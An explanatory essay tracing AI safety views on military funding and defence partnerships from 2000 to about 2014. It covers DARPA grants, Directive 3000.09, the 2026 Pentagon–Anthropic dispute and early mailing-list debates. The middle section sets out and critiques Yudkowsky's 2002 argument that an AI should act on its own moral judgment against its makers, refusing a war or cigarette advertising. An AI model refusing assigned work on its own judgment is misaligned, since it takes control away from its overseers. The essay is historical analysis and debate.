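# How AI safety thinking about military funding and defence partnerships has changed since 2000

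## Four ways to work with the military, and why they are argued about separately

Since about 2000, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm have disagreed about how closely to work with armed forces. Some have refused any connection, while others have taken defence grants or sold software to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The disagreement began on a few internet mailing lists and had reached the courts by 2026, in a case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

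"Working with the military" can mean at least four things. A researcher can take defence money for research. A company can let armed forces use a product it sells to everyone, build tools for them under contract, or build weapons. These differ a good deal in how much the researcher or company knows about the eventual use and how much say they have over it. A strong objection to building weapons may therefore be a weak objection to taking a research grant, and a person can consistently accept one and refuse the other.

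### The four relations

The first way to work with the military is to take its research money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's technical offices, described it in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Someone who knows how an image classifier works can design a sticker that makes it mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA paid research teams, some of which worked with Google researchers, to find defences against such tricks. The teams released open-source tools, and DARPA also passed tools to the Pentagon's own AI office, which can adapt them to military needs. Anyone who wants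 AI to be dependable has reason to welcome this work, but it could also make military targeting more dependable, which gives people who oppose that a reason to object.

Anthropic's Claude is an example of a general product. Businesses and private customers use it for writing, programming and analysis, and a military office can use it for the same tasks or for others its maker never had in mind. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in February and March 2026. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model after buying access to it. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

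When a company builds a tool under contract, the armed forces describe what they need and the supplier makes it. In July 2025 the US Army launched Next Generation Command and Control, a programme to integrate its command systems. The Army gave Lockheed Martin, a long-established arms maker, and Anduril, a newer defence firm, prototype contracts, under which a company develops and tests a tool before any large purchase. Each firm leads its own team of companies, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and both can expect soldiers to use the resulting tools in war.

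Building weapons is the closest way to work with the military. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two combatants, who were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area operators select. An autonomous weapon, in this sense, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack.

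The four relations overlap. Turek remarked that the most efficient way to get a technology into the Pentagon is sometimes to let a company commercialise it first, so research funded by a grant can become a product that the military buys years later. Specialists also disagree about where to separate tools from weapons, so a company that says it will build tools but not weapons is relying on a disputed distinction. Bondar and Mande argue that software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike is itself an autonomous weapon, whatever carries the explosive. That seems right for software that chooses and attacks targets, but they also include any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

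### Defence money in early AI research

The United States founded DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency has funded AI research since the early 1960s, a few years after the field got its name. In 1962 it set up a computing research office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. That office and its successors supported the groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that trained much of the first generation of AI researchers. DARPA also paid for Shakey, an early mobile robot that could plan its own actions, and for the computer network that grew into the internet. In those decades, an AI graduate student at a leading American university could easily have defence funding for a whole degree without any contact with weapons.

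Students protested against military research during the Vietnam War, and in 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only work with a direct relation to a military function. In the 1980s a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed DARPA's plans for battlefield AI, and a few scientists refused defence grants. By 2000, though, opposition to military work was a minority position in computer science, and a proposal that AI researchers keep away from the Pentagon was a break with the field's history.

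DARPA's early grants produced a great deal of open science. This supports the view that the source of the money matters less than the work, though it is unclear how strongly. Turek distinguished DARPA from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science. He said that when DARPA sets out to create a new research community, it starts from a perceived gap in the country's technical capabilities and funds people to fill it. DARPA therefore has a military purpose even though the researchers it funds may not.

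The Pentagon's budget separates its research by how close the work stands to use, and people who draw a line often draw it along these categories:

- **Category 6.1, basic research**, pays for the study of fundamental questions with no particular product in view. A proof about when learning algorithms generalise to new data would fit.
- **Category 6.2, applied research**, is aimed at a recognised need, such as finding out whether a given method can pick out vehicles in aerial photographs.
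- **Category 6.3, advanced technology development**, pays for components and prototypes and for testing them, for instance by putting that recognition software on an experimental aircraft.

Higher numbers cover later stages, up to full development of a system. The best argument for treating 6.1 money as harmless is that university scientists can ordinarily publish the work it funds, so rivals and civilians get the results too. The best reply is that a project's category reflects its purpose when it is funded, and a theorem that improves every image classifier also improves those on military aircraft.

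### Usage policies and contract terms

For general products, the argument is about who sets the limits, which appear in two kinds of document. A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models, and the company writes it and can change it alone. A contract term binds both parties, and neither can change it without the other's consent. If a company's policy forbids weapons work, but its contract with a defence ministry allows more than the policy and takes priority over it, the contract's limits apply. Outsiders can read the policy but often can't read the contract, especially if it is classified.

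In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept contracts that allow the military "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. Under such a contract, the vendor's own list of forbidden uses does not bind the military.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, went further. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must use their contracts to stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum, although officials can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also lists material modification of an AI system among the restricted acts. These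 provisions matter because a company enforces its usage policy by withdrawing the service or changing the model. If it can do neither, it can do little except try persuasion or go to court.

The government has serious reasons for wanting this. A commander cannot plan around software that a supplier may switch off in the middle of an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide when a country uses force. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the military should own its central command software, so that "CEO-level decisions" cannot interrupt it. But the maker usually knows best where its model fails, and the law may permit a use for which the model is not fit.

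### What Directive 3000.09 requires

How much protection the word "lawful" gives depends on the rules behind it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

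Under the directive's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor is able to stop it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already chosen. A missile fired at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone sent out to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group.

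Commanders and operators of both kinds of system must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the judgment may lie in an earlier decision about where to send the weapon and for how long. A human therefore does not have to approve every attack, although people often think the directive requires it.

Most of the directive concerns procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and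 that it will break off or request new instructions if it cannot. They also look for realistic testing, a legal review and, before fielding, proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive requires an acceptable level of risk, and it expressly rejects the reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming materiel, where a salvo of missiles may leave no time for a decision on each one. Non-lethal, non-kinetic systems used against materiel are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms at all. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation,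 lists a provision that would require the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. At its release in 2023, the trade publication Breaking Defense carried a statement that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The lack of a ban is the main complaint, or close to it, in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but still called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the process works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

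The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known public version. The House Armed Services Committee wants the revision to cover mission planning as well. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a lighter revision with tighter definitions, because different groups still mean different things by "autonomous weapons".

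The Pentagon wrote this directive and can rewrite or waive it. An AI supplier that accepts "any lawful use" and relies on the directive to keep a human in charge therefore depends on its customer to leave the directive in force.

### The AI safety community and the older peace movement

Human Rights Watch belongs to a tradition much older than worries about advanced AI. Physicists who had seen the atomic bomb built began organising for arms control in 1945, and humanitarian groups later campaigned for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. People in this tradition care about what weapons do to people, the laws of war and stability between armed states. Some are pacifists, though most are not.

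The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and laboratory staff whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, above all by escaping human control. In 2000 it was a handful of people, many of them technology enthusiasts who wanted advanced AI built, and built safely. By 2026 it had members inside governments and the companies that train the most capable models. It has no formal membership or agreed doctrine, and many people whom others consider part of it dislike the label.

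Pacifists and people who fear losing control of AI can have different worries about the same project. A pacifist considers an autonomous drone an evil even if it works exactly as intended. Someone whose main fear is loss of control may worry less about that drone than about a general AI system with authority over many weapons, or about a contest between states that leaves no time for testing. That person might gladly take defence money for research on keeping AI under control, which many peace activists would refuse to do. Members of both groups have nonetheless supported the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Concern about AI catastrophe doesn't by itself imply any particular view of armies, so people in the AI safety community have had to decide case by case, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

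To compare those answers, it helps to ask which of the four relations was at issue, what reasons people gave at the time rather than later, and who decided. A scientist who turns down a grant decides only for themselves. In a company, the decision may fall to founders, a board or employees who threaten to leave, and since 2026 the government has claimed a larger part in it.

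## The transhumanist mailing lists, 2000 to 2003

Most of what the AI safety community wrote about armed forces in its first years is in the archives of two email lists, Extropians and SL4. Extropians dated from the early 1990s. Its subscribers were transhumanists, who expected technology to let humans live indefinitely and enlarge their minds, and mostly looked forward to it. SL4 carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Eliezer Yudkowsky had devised for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. People at level four could discuss the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours start building minds smarter still.

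Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. His near-book-length manual, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), defined the term as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He expected such a system to begin as a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, and thought it might pass human ability very quickly. He also expected its programmers to make moral mistakes, so the system had to be able to find and correct them. Ideally, he wrote, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been mistaken about what that was.

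Few subscribers had any prospect of building such a machine. A memoir posted on the website LessWrong, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes a scattered group of enthusiasts who gradually understood that they were "all too stupid to help". Their arguments about the military were mostly about other people's projects.

### Military AI on the Extropians list

The Extropians had no common view of armed forces. In April 2000, in a thread on what the military would look like in 2025, one subscriber responded to the expected hardware with "Can you say Kick-ASS!!" Steve Pruitt replied with news of the Smart Sensor Web, a plan to send live sensor data to individual soldiers and squads fighting in cities. He wrote, without apparent concern, that if such trends continued, the military seemed to be preparing for "singularity-enabled warfare".

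On 25 September 2000, a subscriber called J. R. Molloy remarked that the general public had no need to fund AI projects because the US military was already spending millions on them. "This could be a nightmare," Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) replied in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* He asked what it would mean if the world's militaries were in an AI race. If machines able to learn better and faster than people were only a decade away, and the remaining obstacle was a few billion dollars, he argued, armed forces could find the money and set the machines to "work on advancing military science 24 hours a day". He ended with sarcasm about a public that could sit back, sure that all this was many decades off.

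Samantha Atkins (2000) replied within two hours and discussed the timing. She thought a decade "pretty unlikely", because computers as complex as a human brain would need a different physical basis from existing chips, and the software was "not just going to magically come together" afterwards. She guessed that AI would take at least two decades, but added that perhaps she should lower that estimate, since the usual estimate for basic molecular assemblers had dropped from over 20 years to about 12 between March and September. Her minimum held up well. However, she did not address Poley's question about what a race would mean, which would still matter if the race began twenty years later.

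Molloy returned to the subject on 6 October, after another subscriber wrote that the military did little more than "create things like hopping mines". Molloy (2000) pointed out that DARPA was funding the Golem Project at Brandeis University, in which computers evolved designs for simple robots. This information was public on the project's website. He added that "what's not shown is probably the rest of the iceberg", but gave no evidence of undisclosed work. Nobody in these exchanges proposed that AI researchers turn down DARPA's money.

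The same week, Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of an AI company called Webmind, told SL4 that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil from motives of its own. "I do worry, though, about evil humans using AI in evil ways," he wrote. Brian Atkins (2000), the Singularity Institute's director, forwarded the message to the Extropians. In later years, Goertzel presented his views on AI to military officers.

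Goertzel thought it mattered a great deal who owned the AI. Yudkowsky thought the most likely disaster was an accident, in which decent people switched on a machine whose goals they had got slightly wrong. On that view, a general is dangerous because he may not understand what he is building, and the same is true of a professor or a start-up founder. This probably explains why the institute, which published hundreds of pages on the goals of AI systems in 2001, wrote so little about armies.

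### Smarter guns

SL4 subscribers also discussed weapons in March 2001, in a thread called *Military applications of SI*. Jimmy Wales, who had launched Wikipedia with Larry Sanger two months before, took part. His side of the exchange survives in a reply by another subscriber, James Rogers (2001), who quoted him at length.

Wales reasoned that if a dollar bought a thousand or a million times as much computing in 20 or 30 years, machines with good judgment would be cheap. It seemed "obvious" to him that smarter machinery would matter in war. He imagined a heavy machine gun with an automatic mode like the one on his camera. A soldier would carry it and pull the trigger as usual, and the gun would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends. Wales thought this would need very good vision and a lot of work on false positives, but not a full AI. He presented the gun partly as an improvement,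 because machines could supply "cool, clear-headed rational thought" about who was hostile.

Rogers thought Wales had misunderstood what limits weapons. The most advanced American systems then in testing, he wrote, ran on old and slow processors, because a computer could already give directions faster than any mechanism could carry them out. Progress came from stronger and lighter materials. He then went through the gun. Soldiers often have good reason to shoot at things other than people, and a clever machine that declined to do so could ruin a mission. It would have a few hundredths of a second to re-aim, with muzzle blast in its sensors and recoil shaking its optics. And people themselves often can't tell friend from enemy at arm's length. What would the gun do about an enemy in a stolen uniform, or a man in civilian clothes who hides his rifle when he sees it pointed at him? (He also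 doubted that one soldier would be carrying a .50-calibre machine gun anywhere.)

Machines would go on evaluating sensor data, controlling fire and advising commanders, he concluded, "like they are today. Humans will still pull the trigger."

Rogers was making a forecast, and the drone attack near Bakhmut showed some 23 years later that it was wrong. His claim that computing power hardly mattered was the weak part, because recognising objects in images turned out to need enormous amounts of it. His example of the man with the hidden rifle is a better objection, because faster chips don't settle who counts as a combatant. But Rogers used it to argue that the gun was impractical, which gives no one a reason to refuse the work once the engineering improves. Neither man asked whether an SL4 subscriber should help build such a gun.

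### Who would still be running if everyone else stopped

By the summer of 2002 the Extropians were arguing about whether anyone should build a seed AI. Eugen Leitl, the fiercest opponent, wrote that if one were about to take off, his only instructions would be an emergency shutdown, "liberal application of high explosive", or both. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 9 June, in the thread *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, that Leitl had no workable way to stop the research. He argued that trying to slow it down would slow nonprofit and university work before commercial work, "commercial research before military research", and liberal democracies before rogue states.

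This is an early form of what later writers would call the race argument, the claim that if one developer holds back, a less careful one will simply take the lead. It assumes that the groups that give way first to regulation or public disapproval are the ones most likely to have taken care. That is plausible for ordinary regulation, since a university department will give way sooner than a secret laboratory. It is less plausible for a ban that governments agree to impose on their own laboratories, which Yudkowsky dismissed along with the rest of what he called the "slow-things-down" position.

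Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) did consider it, four days later. Leitl had suggested that governments track AI research, hardware purchases and competent researchers. Smigrodzki replied that by 2020, when he expected a desktop computer to match the hardware of a human brain, this would require watching every computer and programmer in the world. That would take political union with China and Russia, or a nuclear war with them. Without union, he argued, competition between states would lead "well-funded military labs" to build superhuman AI long before small terrorist groups did. Like Yudkowsky, he assumed that military laboratories would be among the last to stop, and named none that was close to building superhuman AI.

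Yudkowsky concluded that if military projects were going to continue regardless, a careful nonprofit should succeed before they did. The same premise could instead lead a careful researcher to join a military project to make it safer. Yudkowsky discussed that choice eighteen days after his reply to Leitl.

### Stephen Reed and his employer

The occasion was an argument by Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp in Austin, Texas. The company was building Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts written by hand in formal logic so that a program could draw conclusions from them. When a subscriber to SL4 asked about Cycorp's work in May 2002, Reed (2002) replied with a list. Cyc held over a million assertions about more than 100,000 terms. One DARPA project was funding tools that let experts add knowledge without programming, and another was teaching Cyc to use structured data sources. For a third,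 Cycorp supplied the vocabulary for counter-terrorism software that searched text for relationships among people and things. Cycorp's first product, which looked for ways an adversary could break into a computer network, was in use at "a strategic military facility". Reed went on to manage several DARPA-sponsored projects in seven years at the company, according to a later speaker biography on Sched, a conference programme site.

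He also hoped that Cyc would become a seed AI. The plan was to give it a vocabulary for its own behaviour, then let its stored knowledge govern that behaviour, and build on that. By mid-2002 an SL4 subscriber was pursuing the same ambition as the institute, largely with defence money.

No message has been found in which Reed argues for military work, so his position has to be inferred from Yudkowsky's reply. He seems to have held that if decent people can serve as soldiers and write weapons software, a Friendly AI can do military work too.

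### "Military Friendly AI"

In *Military Friendly AI*, posted to SL4 on 27 June, Yudkowsky (2002) reluctantly agreed with Reed. He began by saying it would be nice to be able to rule out military development of Friendly AI as too dangerous to consider. But he argued that a researcher who could work on a military project in good conscience could build a Friendly AI that advised a battlefield commander or directly controlled a weapon.

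Yudkowsky thought that people who worried that an AI which learned to kill would acquire a taste for it were confusing AI with humans. He argued that killing for what seem to be good reasons may corrupt a person, because people's emotions and self-image change with what they do, but that a Friendly AI would not change in this way unless someone built it to. If its makers sent it into an unjust war while it was still immature, it should "say 'Oops' and get over it" once it matured.

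Yudkowsky gave an extreme example. A researcher tells the AI that the war is in fact unjust, but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because one day it will grow up and save more lives than it took. The researcher adds that the AI is too young to second-guess his ethics and should just do as he asks. Yudkowsky wrote that only a very alien mind could go along with this and suffer no moral after-effects, and that "An AI is that alien."

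He added that he did not intend to develop military AI himself. He gave no reason for this in the post, and none follows from his argument. He allowed that someone might object to the researcher, either because a person who tried this "ethical juggling act" would break down morally or because nobody willing to try it could be trusted with an AI. But he rejected any rule against combat derived from the theory of Friendly AI.

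Yudkowsky did worry that a military project might not let the AI grow up. He illustrated this with an example that he admitted was contrived. Suppose the Singularity Institute asks its main AI to produce smaller AIs, unable to improve themselves, for sale to businesses. One of them chooses which advertisements to show to whom, and a customer complains that it is refusing to target cigarette advertisements. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute would refund the money and "then have an enormous celebration".

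Celebrating the refusal makes sense only on his account of moral growth. Nobody had told the program that cigarette advertising was wrong, and by building and selling it to target advertisements, its makers had implied that doing so was fine. To refuse, it would have had to notice that their reasons did not cover this case and trust its own conclusion over theirs. A Friendly AI needs that ability to repair its programmers' mistakes once it is far more intelligent than they are. The institute would therefore count the refusal as a milestone and reinforce whatever had produced it, whereas an ordinary software company would treat it as a bug.

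Yudkowsky suspected that if the same program were in an army and refused to fight a particular war, the project would first overrule it, which would waste the opportunity. The project's staff would then probably try to talk it out of its objection, with rationalisations for the war and for its own continued service as a tool. If this worked, it could cripple the AI's development by teaching the parts of the system that correct moral errors to accept bad arguments. If the AI saw through the arguments and still refused, the staff might alter it directly to "bring it back into line", which he wrote would definitely break it.

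This position rested on a distinction between building a mind and building a tool. An army can copy a tool and expect every copy to behave the same way, whoever holds it. Yudkowsky imagined two copies of one Friendly AI on opposite sides of a war. He strongly suspected that if the copies could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. He drew on the economist Robin Hanson's argument that fully rational agents who know each other to be rational and honest can't go on disagreeing about a matter of fact. The two copies would share their evidence, agree on who was in the right, and act on it. Friendly AI was therefore compatible with a "soldier of conscience", who would rather die than fight for the wrong side, but not with "the development of weapons".

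This is why he was suspicious of weapons grants. "Is this the kind of thing that ordinarily gets specified in a DARPA grant?" he asked. "Is it the sort of thing that can be explained to a general?" As an outsider to the military, he did not claim to know, but if someone who knew the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to develop a seed AI with money meant for a weapons system.

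He said this reason did not apply only to armies. Commercial owners might cripple an AI in the same way, and so might anyone who has authority over the developers and "cares about X more than the Singularity".

### Whether the argument holds

The argument applies only to an AI that reasons about right and wrong and can improve its reasoning, and no such AI existed in 2002. Reed's own inventory of what Cyc lacked included goal-directed behaviour, self-initiated tasks and self-modifying code. A general who wanted a docile tool could use Cyc as it was without suppressing anything. The post therefore contained no objection to Cycorp's work for DARPA, or to category 6.1 grants for basic research, which seldom involve a commander who needs an obedient system.

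In the cigarette example, even the right kind of AI might refuse the advertisements either out of moral insight or because a labelling error made it take cigarettes for fireworks, and the customer's complaint would be the same in both cases. Yudkowsky stipulates in his story that the program has got its morals right. Real developers would have to find that out, and an army would have to do so under fire. He came close to acknowledging this difficulty a year later, on the AGI and SL4 lists. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that he would trust a programmer more than an infant Friendly AI, since the infant would probably have neither better values nor a better understanding of the world. A young AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all", and if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, "maybe with its own humane veto". The veto keeps some of the 2002 position. The rest is hard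 to reconcile with using a Friendly AI in war while it is still young, and a commander could have cited it to justify overruling one.

The premise of honesty also raises problems. *Military Friendly AI* says that only two things could permanently damage a Friendly AI: telling it something you don't believe, and giving bad feedback to its self-correction mechanisms. The researcher who admits that the war is unjust is being honest, but he also tells the AI to stop questioning his ethics and get on with it. If the AI learns from that instruction, it has received the kind of feedback Yudkowsky warned against. Perhaps one such request does no harm and repeated ones do, but Yudkowsky did not say where the line fell. Military secrecy also makes honesty harder, since a researcher with a clearance may not be free to tell the system what a mission is for, or may not know.

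His comparison also favoured the civilians. In the commercial case the AI belonged to the Singularity Institute, which existed to encourage moral growth and could easily refund a customer. In the military case it belonged to a project with no such purpose. An advertising company with shareholders might have "fixed" the program within the hour. The remaining difference is that a refusal would lose an advertiser some sales but could lose a commander a battle. That gives the military a stronger motive to suppress objections. It also gives the military a better excuse, because a commander is responsible for soldiers who may die if a system stops working when it chooses.

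Armies do not want pure obedience even from human soldiers. American soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and an officer could have told Yudkowsky that a machine with the same duty was easy enough to explain to a general. That would have been only a partial answer, because a soldier may refuse to shoot prisoners but has no general legal right to refuse to fight in a war he considers unjust, as Yudkowsky's AI might. Yudkowsky was asking whether an army could tolerate refusals from the machine itself, whereas the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 concerned refusals by a supplier.

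The post's largest omission is the people on the other side. Yudkowsky considers what combat would do to the AI, but not the harm to those an immature AI might kill in an unjust war, who would not be helped by its "Oops". He could fairly reply that he was asking only whether the theory of Friendly AI forbids combat, and that ordinary ethics still applied to everyone involved. His conclusion does depend on a researcher who can do military work in good conscience. But he left it to others to argue about when anyone can do so, and the post offers no argument against pacifism.

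No replies in the thread have been found, including any from Reed, who was the obvious person to say whether DARPA would accept a soldier of conscience.

### Government, and who would pay

No statement of a Singularity Institute policy on defence money has come to light either. The nearest thing is a sentence Yudkowsky wrote in May 2003, in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) had warned that rich organisations would end up with the breakthrough in AI, whoever made it, by hiring the researchers, buying the results or, in the case of governments, seizing them. Yudkowsky replied, "SIAI is a nonprofit, and I am not for sale at any price." He called this his own choice, which was all he controlled. His reply leaves open whether the institute would have accepted an unconditional DARPA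 grant.

The dispute shows how little the institute and many of its allies trusted the state. Hibbard expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued "political and military power". He proposed a public movement that would force elected governments to regulate AI, with an agency to inspect the work. *Creating Friendly AI* had already predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". When Hibbard wrote that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, Yudkowsky added that the same was true of trusting "the good intentions and competence of governments". Hibbard afterwards complained of his opponents' "contempt for the democratic process".

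This distrust predated the dispute. In September 2000, when some Extropians were discussing force as a way to stop dangerous AI, Yudkowsky told them that any system of coercion would make things worse. "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope," he wrote. His distrust was not specific to the military. He told Hibbard that a government that tried to build an AI to serve its own power would fail to control it, and that people who fought over what values an AI should have were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He feared that people who did not understand AI might use the largest computers to produce one by brute force, a risk that applied to rich companies as well as rich military laboratories.

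Yudkowsky's confidence in his theory did not last long after the post about combat. He had told SL4 that Friendly AI theory left no "wiggle room" for predicting that something awful would happen to an AI in combat. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recounts how he came to see, late in 2002, that a sound argument for a course of action did not make it safe, because "Nature was still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you." The next spring he described *Creating Friendly AI* to Hibbard as "confessedly incomplete". By June 2006 he was asking people to link to a newer introduction instead, according to a message from Hibbard (2006) that quotes him. His concession to Reed had followed from the old theory, so anyone who later wanted to put a young AI in charge of a weapon needed a new reason to think that the AI would come to no harm.

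## Government AI projects and the race argument, 2009 to 2014

Between 2009 and 2014, people who feared advanced AI wrote less about how combat would affect a machine's character and more about which government would build the machine first. Yudkowsky had remarked during a mailing-list quarrel in 2002 that a slowdown would reach military laboratories late. A law professor, a philosopher and several researchers now developed this idea into full arguments about competition between states, drawing some of their reasoning from soldiers.

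### Ben Goertzel's talk to officers

In 2000, Ben Goertzel told SL4 that he worried about evil people using AI. In 2009, he spoke to an audience about half of whom were uniformed officers. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots* (2009), he recalled an urge to serenade them with "Give Peace a Chance". He had joined his parents on many marches against the Vietnam War as a child, and wrote that he was still generally anti-war. But his main political aim was now a smooth path to a good Singularity, and if military force could help with that, it "has to be considered as a potentially positive thing".

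One speaker that day wanted an international ban on lethal decisions by machines, like the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, partly to prevent an arms race. Goertzel told the audience that nobody could enforce the ban. He said that automatic systems were going to control missiles and tanks anyway, and that a robot forbidden to decide to kill might still be free to enter a situation where killing was the only rational choice. He also said that rival states would never let each other inspect their robots' software.

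He is right that where to draw the line is a problem for anyone drafting a treaty. His point about inspection is weaker, because the 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspection regime either, and there is little sign that states have broken it.

Some officers feared that others would pull ahead if the United States held back from developing intelligent battlebots. They were interested in Goertzel's report that Chinese AI researchers were well funded and enthusiastic. He sensed that the officers had little fear of China itself but worried that it might pass the technology to someone hostile.

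A fighter pilot told Goertzel that aircrew must memorise hundreds of rules of engagement, which change with the politics. Nobody can recall them all in flight, so pilots rely on intuition, and the pilot concluded that an AI could not make such judgements. Goertzel understood the point because he had once worked on a simulation for a military agency in which soldiers who followed every rule of doctrine behaved unlike real ones. But he thought an AI could remember all the rules and might also learn the judgement that comes with experience.

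Even so, Goertzel did not have "a great gut feeling about superintelligent battlebots". He hoped that he and his colleagues would create a benevolent superhuman AI before smart battlebots became widespread. Yudkowsky had much the same plan in 2002. Goertzel's plan left open whether he would have worked on a battlebot himself.

### John McGinnis's alternative to prohibition

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, called "overblown" both the fear that machines would escape human control and the fear that they would make war more destructive. He cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the view that a machine need not share the human desire for power, since evolution did not shape it. An AI might well be indifferent to human welfare, but he thought programmers could correct indifference much more easily than malevolence.

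McGinnis rejected every form of prohibition. If the United States gave up AI, he argued, "rogue nations" would have more reason to develop it. He thought a global treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and be harder to inspect, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure while "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist at Sun Microsystems, had proposed that scientists swear an oath against research that might displace humanity. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast. He also expected governments to prevent some from keeping the oath and companies to tempt others to break it. Even a willing scientist, he argued, could not tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

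McGinnis wanted the government to fund civilian research on friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that promised both progress and safeguards. He thought a prize would probably not work, because nobody could yet define what should win it. He noted that the Singularity Institute agreed with him that giving up AI was infeasible, but that it seemed to want the government not to intervene. McGinnis thought friendly AI needed public money to develop faster than less friendly kinds.

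McGinnis also defended battlefield robots. He argued that they would make armies less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, and that a country risking only machines could more readily use stun guns and other non-lethal force. They would also give an advantage to the United States, which he regarded as the best enforcer of a peaceful order. He saw little conflict between robot weapons and friendly AI, because the weapons need not have general intelligence. If competition did lead countries to put strong AI in weapons, he trusted the United States and other advanced countries to constrain it better than anyone else would.

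His plan funded weapons work and friendly AI separately, so a safety researcher would not have needed a defence grant. But it requires AI research to be too cheap and scattered for any government to police, yet slow enough elsewhere for a modest American programme to stay ahead, and it is hard to have both. The idea of AI research in a garage is also out of date, since companies now train the leading models in enormous data centres, which inspectors could find. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an example of an international agreement against superintelligence that MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published in November 2025.

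### An AI Manhattan Project

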